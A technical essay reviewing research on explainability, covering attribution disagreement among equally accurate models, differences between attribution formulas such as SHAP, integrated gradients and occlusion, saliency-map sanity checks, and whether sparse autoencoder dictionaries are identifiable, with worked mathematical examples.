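Model A computes 3x₁ + x₂ and model B computes x₁ + 3x₂, and each outputs "yes" if its result is positive. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in the data, A and B always give the same label. If both features average zero, the SHAP scores for the input (1, 1) are (3, 1) for A and (1, 3) for B, so the rankings are reversed. But we don't need SHAP to see that A and B are different functions, because on the input (2, 1), A computes 7 and B computes 5.

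Thackshanaramana's formal definition requires two models to give the same label on a whole dataset, as A and B do. The experiments require the labels to match only on the case being compared. The models in them also weren't quite equally accurate, since XGBoost averaged 82.7% and logistic regression 79.2%.

Like the two XOR recipes, models with the same output on every input receive the same SHAP scores if the reference data are the same. In a proof, Thackshanaramana uses this property to argue that tree-based models come to agree as the data grow. Apart from estimation error, the study's disagreements are therefore between different functions whose outputs fall on the same side of a threshold, not between two mechanisms for the same function.

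Checking that a new model makes the same decisions as the old one doesn't show that its attributions are the same, and replacing trees with a linear model will often change them. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of available models for each case. When the average over four models was above 0.7, the probability that a fifth agreed was 89.2%, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. A user can therefore take a low average as a warning that another good model would give a different explanation, but the average doesn't show which explanation is right about its own model.

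The theorem is less convincing. It applies when the true function contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. It states that tree-based models' attributions then agree with one another more than with those of linear models, by an amount that does not vanish with more data. The argument is that only the trees can learn the interaction, so their SHAP scores contain a term that the linear models' scores lack. But this is also a reason for the functions themselves to differ. In the proof's example, the answer is "yes" when the product of two features exceeds a threshold, which, as the paper notes, no linear model can represent. With enough data, then, no linear model could match the trees' labels, and the pair would fail the theorem's condition.

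There is also a simple counterexample. Let the true score be (x₁ + x₂)³, where the features are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric about zero with variance σ². This function contains an interaction, and the linear model x₁ + x₂ gives the same yes/no label on every input. With only two features, the difference between their SHAP scores is the difference between what each contributes when revealed alone:

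φ₁ − φ₂ = (x₁³ + 3σ²x₁) − (x₂³ + 3σ²x₂)

This is positive exactly when x₁ is greater than x₂. For the linear model the difference is x₁ − x₂, which has the same sign. Both models therefore rank the two features in the same order on every input, and the gap that the theorem guarantees is zero. The mistake in the proof is to assume that a change in the sign of one feature's score must change the ranking. An interaction can produce a lasting gap but doesn't always.

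### Networks that start from different weights

Models of the same class can disagree a great deal, as the neural networks in the table show. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, investigated which kind of randomness in training causes this disagreement. They trained networks in pools of 100. In each pool, they varied only the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In further pools, they varied all three. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets.

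From each pool they kept the models whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best, trying ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared attributions for pairs of models that predicted the same class for the same input, using four methods:

- vanilla gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input feature;
- integrated gradients, which add up such responses along a path from a reference input;
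- occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in the output;
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time.

Their measure of agreement was the share of top features that two attributions have in common. If each list contains the k highest-scoring features, then

overlap = (number of features in both lists) / k

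and they set k to 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of all the features.

On the tabular data, attributions generally overlapped least between models with different initial weights, and Apicella and colleagues describe these attributions as often "markedly different". Changing the order of the examples or the dropout made less difference. The four attribution methods gave consistent trends, so the result doesn't depend on which one is used. Different methods can also give different attributions for a single model, however.

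The number of good models was a poor guide to how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights spread the accuracies most widely, so fewer models came within the tolerance. But these models shared fewer top features than those in the larger sets, which came from varying the order or the dropout.

The effect of initial weights was weaker on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that coincidental overlap is more likely when the top 10% contains hundreds of values, but two random lists that each contain 10% of the features share 10% of their entries on average, however many features there are. Their other suggestion, that image networks learn similar low-level features from any starting point, is more promising. They can't test it with these data because the image networks also had a different architecture.

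The study matches models only on whether they choose the same class, so the models may compute different functions. Apicella and colleagues say low overlap is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

Boosted decision trees can also disagree widely with one another about which features matter. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify the object in a traffic scene that caused a car's action. They kept 100 boosted-tree models and 32 graph neural networks, and measured agreement on the ranking of 42 to 45 features with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. For 100 models, a W of 0.32 is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.31 between pairs, which is lower than Thackshanaramana's 0.415 between trees and logistic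 regression. Some of the disagreement arises because the models didn't always pick the same object. When the researchers counted only correct predictions, W rose to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the networks. The models agreed more on the few most influential features than on the full ranking.

### Using the disagreement to judge explanations

If equally good models can have different attributions, a check that rewards the same attribution for all of them is flawed. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) base their evaluation method, AXE, on this idea. They argue that explanations should change when models decide differently, but not when models differ only on inputs that never occur.

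For each case, AXE takes the n features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the k cases in the dataset most similar on those features alone. It uses the model's labels for those neighbours to predict the model's label for the original case. The explanation method's score is the share of cases for which this prediction is correct.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on a known way to hide discrimination. An adversary builds a model that decides by race or gender on every real case but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME generate, so that these methods attribute its decisions to harmless features. In ten combinations of dataset and attack, the researchers used AXE and two older measures, which perturb features and record the change in the output, to score explanations that named the protected feature against explanations that named the harmless ones. AXE scored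 the correct explanation higher all ten times. Of the older measures, one failed three times and the other seven.

The test suits AXE because, on real data, the manipulated models' decisions depend only on the protected feature, which makes that feature the best predictor of their labels. AXE assumes that, in general, the features that best predict a model's labels are the ones that matter to the model. If x₂ always equals x₁, an explanation that cites x₂ scores as well as one that cites x₁, even for a model that uses only x₁. The only information AXE uses about a model is its labels on the dataset. Models A and B from the earlier example always give the same labels, so AXE would score any explanation the same for both. AXE can help to tell models apart only when their decisions differ somewhere in the data.

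Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, change the inputs instead. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, checks whether a program's outputs are related in the expected way when nobody knows the correct output. Two of the study's five tests compare models within the Rashomon set. If two models have the same top feature, shifting that feature should move both predictions in the same direction. If they have different top features, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does.

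The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine, and tested them on 50 inputs from each dataset. When two models shared a top feature, the expected pattern failed in only 1–2% of comparisons for houses and 14% for wine. When the top features differed, it failed in 66–76%, but they differed in only 10–12% of comparisons with SHAP and at most 3% with LIME.

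Spieker and colleagues take the high failure rate as a sign that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method and not from the models. The test assumes that a feature's importance is the model's response to a fixed shift in that feature, and that two models with different top features must differ in a particular way. Exact attributions can break the second assumption. Take these two linear models at the input (1, 1, 1), with all averages zero:

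- Model C: 5x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃
- Model D: 3x₁ + 3.6x₂ + 3.4x₃

Both output 10. Their exact SHAP scores equal their weights, so C's top feature is x₁ and D's is x₂. But C responds more strongly than D to x₂, with a weight of 4 against 3.6, so the pair fails the test. Both attributions are correct, and the pair fails because D spreads its reliance more evenly. Poor attributions may still explain the failures in the experiment, but the failure rate alone doesn't show that they do, and Spieker and colleagues accept that a failed test does not always mean a faulty explanation. Shifting one feature at a time can also create unrealistic inputs.

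If C and D fit a dataset equally well, their attributions can both be faithful even though x₃ scores 1 in C and 3.4 in D, because each score describes a single model. A researcher who trained only C might report that x₃ hardly matters to the outcome, although the data support D just as well.

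## What a feature attribution can show about one model

Models C and D have different attributions because they compute different functions. A single model can also have several attributions, because researchers use many formulas for scoring features, and two formulas can give different scores even when both calculations are exact.

### Four formulas and a redundant feature

Let f be the model, x the input whose output we want to explain, and x′ a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of the features. Four common formulas for the score of feature i are:

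- gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the derivative at x
- occlusion: f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)
- integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα
- Shapley value: Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

In the Shapley formula, d is the number of features and the sum covers every set S of features other than i. The value v(S) is the output when the features in S have their values from x and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

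Each formula measures a different effect of a feature on the output. Gradient times input measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the feature, scaled by the feature's value. Occlusion measures how much the output changes when we remove the feature and keep all the others. Integrated gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and measures how much of the change in output comes through this feature. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding the feature over every order in which the features can be added.

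For the function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), attribution methods give x₁ different scores. The output is 1 if either feature is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1, 1), so gradient times input gives 0. Occlusion also gives 0, because setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives 0.5, because both features equal α on the straight line from the baseline, and the derivative there, 1 − α, averages 0.5. The Shapley value is also 0.5, the average of the 1 that x₁ adds to the output when it is added first and the 0 it adds when it is added second. The scores for x₂ are the same by symmetry.

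The product x₁x₂, which Sarpong and Commey use as their own example, makes a useful comparison:

| Scores at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either feature is enough) | x₁x₂ (both features are necessary) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

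None of these scores is wrong. In the first model, x₁ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 1 but fully determines it when x₂ is 0. Gradient times input and occlusion measure the effect of x₁ only with x₂ at 1, while the other two formulas also cover cases where x₂ is lower or absent. So (0, 0) doesn't mean that the model ignores both features, nor does (0.5, 0.5) mean that removing one feature would halve the output.

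Integrated gradients and Shapley values are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). That total is 1 for both models, and since the two features are interchangeable, each gets half. These methods therefore can't distinguish a model in which either feature is enough from one that needs both. Occlusion can, because its scores add up to 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

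Attribution formulas can disagree even when a model has no redundant features. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a one-feature model, 1 − e^(−5x), evaluated at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Occlusion and integrated gradients both give the feature a score of 0.993, which is how much the output rises between the baseline and the input. Gradient times input gives only 0.034, because the curve is almost flat at x = 1.

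### Disagreement in practice

Different attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this "the disagreement problem" and measured it for six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a set of perturbations and a rule for absent features. They advise researchers to check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compare the methods' baselines and rules, and measure each method's estimation error against a longer run before reporting a disagreement.

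This is good advice, but the principle behind it is too strong, because the difference between two exact scores can be evidence about the function. Occlusion and Shapley values test different combinations of features, so the principle implies that their disagreement reflects only the choice of method. In the table, however, a feature with an occlusion score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 is redundant, while one with scores of 1 and 0.5 works only in combination with another feature. A low median correlation across many predictions is much weaker evidence, because it mixes such differences with estimation error and mismatched baselines.

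### Smooth and sparse maps of the same model

Researchers often process a map further to make it easier to read. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(x + εₙ)

For image classifiers, this removes much of the speckle from the map.

Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, max(x₁, x₂), and the input is (1.1, 1). The gradient is (1, 0), because only the larger feature affects the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, x₁ is larger in about 53% of the copies, so SmoothGrad gives about (0.53, 0.47). With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives about (0.76, 0.24). Keeping only the top score makes the attribution sparse again.

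These maps look much like the lasso and ridge weights, (0.95, 0) and (0.52, 0.43). But lasso and ridge produced two different models, whereas these maps all describe the same model. A sparse attribution map is therefore evidence that the model uses few features only if we know that nobody made the map sparse afterwards.

Sarpong and Commey show that when SmoothGrad averages the signed gradients of f over noisy copies of an input x, the result is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, and so a correct map of that model. The blurred model's output at x is the average of f over the noisy copies. However, Sarpong and Commey's own formula for SmoothGrad averages the absolute values of the gradients, which does not give the gradient of any blurred model.

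### Different maps at the same output

A small change in the input can also change a gradient map greatly. In the max model, moving the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) leaves the output at 1.01 but changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that barely visible changes to an image can bring its attribution map close to a chosen target map while the classifier's outputs stay almost constant. In one case, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat. They tested six attribution methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using 100 images for each method. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

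Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The inputs that share an output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. They prove that this change in direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. Networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if positive and 0 otherwise, have surfaces with kinks.

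Their remedy is to compute the map from a copy of the network with rounded kinks, while the original network still makes the predictions. This recovered the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took more computation. Both remedies work by describing a smoother function than the one that makes the prediction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the manipulated maps as two explanations that fit equally well but have very different content. That is fair if the question is why the network classifies the picture as a dog, since two pictures that look identical should have the same answer. But a gradient map gives the slope of the function at one input, and both maps are correct in that narrower sense because the slope is different at the altered image.

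### Can a map show the internal steps?

We can also write x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). One network might subtract the product from the sum, and another might multiply the two complements and subtract the result from 1. As with the two XOR recipes, all four attribution formulas give both networks the same scores, so the scores can't show which steps a network took. This is true even of the gradient. Software computes it by working backwards through the layers, but the result is the slope of the function, which is the same for both networks.

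Some attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), depend on a network's internal steps. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. These methods can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

For example, two networks both output x₁ when the inputs are positive:

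- Network E: relu(x₁)
- Network F: relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₂)

One common LRP rule passes the score back in proportion to positive contributions only. At the input (1, 1), E's map is (1, 0). In F, the rule gives the whole score to the first hidden unit because the second contributes negatively. It then splits the score equally between that unit's inputs, so F's map is (0.5, 0.5).

The difference LRP detects is real, because F's hidden units do use x₂. But the map doesn't show that the effect of x₂ cancels out later. A network that computes relu((x₁ + x₂)/2) also gets (0.5, 0.5), and there x₂ does affect the output. So LRP only partly overcomes the limit. It can distinguish some networks that compute the same function, but it doesn't identify the steps.

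Scores for the hidden units reveal more. Conductance, which Sarpong and Commey describe as integrated gradients extended to internal neurons, gives F's two units scores of 2 and −1 for a baseline of (0, 0), which shows the cancellation. Researchers can score the features of a sparse autoencoder in a similar way. These scores still depend on choosing the right units, and they don't show which inputs each unit uses.

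### Maps from networks with random weights

A method can also use a network's internals and still produce a map that has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps (images of each pixel's score) before and after.

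When the researchers randomised the model's layers, maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the scores still ranked similarly by size. But when the comparison included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both formulas multiply by the input or by its difference from the baseline. If the baseline is 0, a pixel with a value of 0 therefore scores 0 under any weights, and the outline of the picture stays visible. Sarpong and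 Commey's table marks both methods as passing, but only the signed comparison supports that.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a casual viewer could take them for a sensible explanation.

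A method is useless for debugging a model if its map stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. Passing this test shows little, however, since even an arbitrary checksum of the weights would pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, is sensitive to randomised weights.

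*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the sanity checks also depends on the data. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation's maps highlighted the right object, and both it and plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation's original failure may therefore be partly due to the use of images with one main object, where any method that traces edges will seem to find what matters.

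### The impossibility theorem

The maps discussed so far may not show the model's steps. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular attribution methods can also fail to show how the output would change if we changed a feature.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and take three models:

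| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 0 | 1 | none |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | falls |

Any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in all three, so the score gives no information about how the model behaves near the input.

The theorem extends this to many features under certain conditions. The method must be complete and "linear", meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. The class of models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours we want to tell apart with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

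Under these conditions, no rule based only on the scores can reliably tell one local behaviour from another. If a rule is right in at least a share p of cases for every model with the first behaviour, and at least a share q for every model with the second, then p + q is at most 1, a total that random guessing also reaches.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested SHAP and integrated gradients on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

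Despite the theorem, researchers can still learn how a model responds to its features in several ways. If a model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Researchers can also always change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to a group of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

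The theorem limits what we can infer from the scores of SHAP, which is both complete and linear. This is a narrower result than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that summary. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, but the proof relies on there being several equally good models, so it does not apply to a single fixed model.

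### Stating the question first

Sarpong and Commey accept that every attribution relies on assumptions, but argue that a score is informative once those assumptions are explicit. Their ten-item checklist for published studies includes the exact output that the scores explain, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the rule for absent features, any smoothing or thresholding of the map, and the result of a randomisation test.

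The reply works for the redundant model. "With the baseline (0, 0), removing x₁ alone leaves the output unchanged" is a precise, true statement that anyone can check by running the model twice. But fully disclosing how a score was computed doesn't change what it measures, so we have to choose the question before the formula. In the three one-feature models, the baseline is explicit and the score of 1 is correct, but we still can't tell whether raising the feature would help.

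To test whether two features are redundant, for instance, we can remove each one alone and then both together. For x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, the output falls by 0, 0 and 1. The joint removal is needed because a model that ignores both features would also give 0 for each one alone. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. But 20 features form more than a million possible groups, so researchers need some idea of which ones to test.

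These removals show that the inputs are redundant, but they don't show whether the network has two separate routes. It might have one route for each feature, or it might add the features in a single unit and cap the total at 1. Both designs give the same output for every combination of present and absent features, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

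## Why good reconstruction does not fix the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations at one layer of a model, recorded while the model reads a large amount of text. In practice, many dictionaries of directions can rebuild these activations well, so we cannot tell from a low reconstruction error which directions make them up.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

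SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions. This works because only a few features are present at once. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model about to predict the word "burglary", whose activation mixes a "muddy footprint" direction with a "broken window" direction. In symbols,

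h = Fx

where the columns of F are the true feature directions and x lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Researchers observe only h. They hope that the SAE's dictionary D will match F and that its code z will match x.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder subtracts the offset b from the activation and compares the result with a detector wⱼ for each feature, giving uⱼ = wⱼ·(h − b) + cⱼ.
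2. A sparsity rule sets most of these values to zero. The result is the code z.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = b + Dz.
4. The training algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then rescales each column of D to length 1.

Without the rescaling, training could lower a penalty on the coefficients for free by doubling a direction and halving its coefficient.

Three sparsity rules are common. Here is what each does to four features with u = (3, 1, 0.2, −1):

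| Rule | Code | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty: set negative values to zero | (3, 1, 0.2, 0) | squared error + λ × sum of coefficients |
| TopK with k = 1: keep the k largest values | (3, 0, 0, 0) | squared error |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.5: keep values above a learned threshold | (3, 1, 0, 0) | squared error + λ × number of active features |

The L1 penalty gradually pushes the weights until fewer coefficients are positive. It also makes the remaining coefficients too small. If a single feature has true strength a, the coefficient z that minimises (a − z)² + λz is a − λ/2. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it limits the number of active features without penalising the size of their coefficients.

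### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose every activation is a·v, where v is a fixed direction of length 1 and a is a positive number that varies from token to token. The obvious dictionary contains v. Another contains two tilted directions,

d₊ = ½v + (√3/2)u and d₋ = ½v − (√3/2)u

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. Each makes an angle of 60° with v, on opposite sides. If both have the coefficient a, the parts along u cancel:

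a·d₊ + a·d₋ = a·v

Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error. A TopK rule with k of at least 2 allows either dictionary and gives both the same loss. An L1 penalty favours the dictionary with v because its coefficients add up to a, while those of the tilted pair add up to 2a.

Any angle θ below 90° would work, with coefficients of a/(2 cos θ), and so would any u perpendicular to v. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use this construction to prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such data perfectly. If a can also be negative, the construction needs four tilted directions instead of two. Two of these SAEs can have very different features. If they tilt by 60° towards perpendicular choices of u, no feature in one has a cosine above 0.25 with any feature in the other.

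Real activations can come close to this case. Language models produce a few extremely large values, known as massive activations, and Delisle and Tan found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied lay along a single direction. They then added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2. Among the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, the share that reappeared in another training run rose from 6% to 95%. Reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%, so someone checking only those two numbers would have missed the difference. Most of the 50 features were still tilted, so the penalty mainly made the same tilted features recur across runs instead of replacing them with a single aligned one.

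When one direction accounts for most of the variance, the error score can also look good even if the SAE reconstructs the rest poorly. One SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

The tilted pair can also mislead anyone who tests features by removing them. When both directions are at 80° to v, removing d₊ alone leaves a large uncancelled part along u and produces about eight times the squared error of removing both. A researcher might conclude that d₊ is vital to the network, even though the activation contained only v.

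A lower L1 penalty is not evidence about the mechanism either. If two separate parts of the network always write d₊ and d₋ together, the tilted dictionary is closer to the mechanism, but the penalty is still lower with v.

### When a sparse code is unique

Mathematicians worked out conditions under which a sparse code is unique long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The simplest conditions assume that we already know the dictionary and need to find only the code.

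Suppose two different codes, z and z′, each have at most k non-zero coefficients and give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of at most 2k columns of D is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set. So if

spark(D) > 2k

no activation has two codes with k or fewer features. A dictionary with v, d₊ and d₋ has a spark of 3, because v = d₊ + d₋. One-feature codes are therefore unique, but two-feature codes need not be, and a·v has one of each.

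Finding the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. A cruder test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. Codes are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For v, d₊ and d₋ the coherence is ½, so the test again guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

This test can't show that the codes of an SAE of ordinary size are unambiguous. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 768-dimensional activations, and allowed 40 active features at a time. By the Welch bound, any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.0325. Even a dictionary that reached this minimum would pass the test only up to k = 15 active features. Failing the test doesn't prove that the codes are ambiguous, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

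A less strict condition is the restricted isometry property, which requires D to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Suppose this holds, with δ below 1, for all codes with up to 2k non-zero coefficients. If two k-feature codes both rebuild an activation to within a distance ε, then D(z − z′) has a length of at most 2ε, and therefore

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ)

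In this case, a low error forces the codes to be similar. But the condition is hard to check, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features out of 4,096.

Even if a dictionary passed, that would not be enough to fix an SAE's features. The theorems describe the best sparse code, which an algorithm has to search for, but an SAE's encoder only multiplies by a matrix once and applies a threshold. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of this on artificial data by comparing which features were active for the same input in pairs of SAEs from separate training runs. The active features overlapped by 49% with the SAEs' own encoders, and by 91% with the same dictionaries and a search algorithm that adds one feature at a time.

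Nobody knows the dictionary in advance, or even how many features it should contain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a simplified SAE can have a unique best solution, which recovers the true features. The result requires the SAE to have exactly as many features as the data, the true features to be so rare that two almost never occur together, and no two of their directions to have a positive cosine.

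Cui and colleagues give an example in which two features occur together. The features have strengths 1.0 and 0.8 and point in opposite directions, so the activation contains only the difference, 0.2. An SAE with the right dictionary gives them the coefficients 0.2 and 0 and reconstructs the activation perfectly. No method could recover 1.0 and 0.8 from the activation alone, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. The limitation is therefore not specific to SAEs, although Cui and colleagues present it as a weakness of SAEs.

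### Training for repeatable features

Nelson and colleagues ask whether two training runs on the same data give the same features, leaving aside whether those features are the true ones. They call an SAE identifiable if the features from the two runs differ at most in order and sign.

They begin with a proof that fixing the dictionary does not always determine which features are active. For certain dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses some of the problematic directions has an alternative with the same error bound but different active features. The construction places two pairs of directions in one plane. For example, the activation (3, 3) is 3·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1), but it is also √5 times the unit direction along (2, 1) plus √5 times the unit direction along (1, 2). The abstract describes the theory as showing that SAEs are "highly unstable", which overstates the result. The theorem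 shows that a badly arranged dictionary can leave the code undetermined, and the dictionary in the proof packs every direction into a space of only k dimensions. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained dictionaries resemble this one.

The researchers then made three changes to a TopK SAE. They let coefficients be negative and kept the k largest by absolute value, so that one feature could replace a pair pointing in opposite directions. They added a penalty on similar directions among features likely to be active together. If S is the set of the 2k features with the largest values before the sparsity rule, the penalty is

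(1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in S

This is a tractable substitute for restricted isometry because it considers only combinations that occur in the data. Finally, they replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

They tested each version on artificial data with 4,096 known directions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In the table, overlap between two runs is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. Similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched features.

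| Version | Artificial data: error | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: error | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

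On artificial data, the full set of changes works almost perfectly. On the language model Pythia, no version has both lower error and higher overlap than plain TopK. The most repeatable version simply allows negative coefficients, and its error is slightly higher than plain TopK's. The five-step encoder has the lowest error but the least repeatable dictionary. Two of its runs agree less on which features are active than two runs of plain TopK do, although the sizes of their coefficients differ less. Results on DINOv2, a vision model, also show a trade-off between error and overlap.

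Nelson and colleagues claim only near-identifiability. Under their main theorem, the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs agree up to a tolerance if both SAEs have low error, their features satisfy the restricted isometry condition in the combinations that occur, and the data is varied enough that, for example, no two features always occur together. The tolerance shrinks to zero as the error does, but real SAEs have errors well above zero. The isometry condition covers only the training data, so the researchers make no promises about new kinds of data. They also say they cannot claim to recover the true features.

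They argue that two SAEs cannot both be correct if they give different candidate mechanisms. This is true of rival accounts at the same level of detail, but two accurate dictionaries could differ in how much detail they give. For example, one might have a single feature for dogs and another might have a feature for each breed.

### Structure that comes from the penalty

The breeds of dog are a real difficulty for SAEs because activations may not be sums of independent, rarely active features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) works out what an L1 penalty does to other kinds of data. The results describe the best possible dictionary, without restricting the encoder to a simple one.

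Suppose a network represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the dog is a labrador. Most dogs then have the activation (1, 0), and labradors have (1, 1). These two dictionaries rebuild both exactly:

| Dictionary | Total coefficients, other dogs | Total coefficients, labradors |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for dog, (0, 1) for labrador | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) for dog, (1, 1)/√2 for labrador | 1 | 1.41 |

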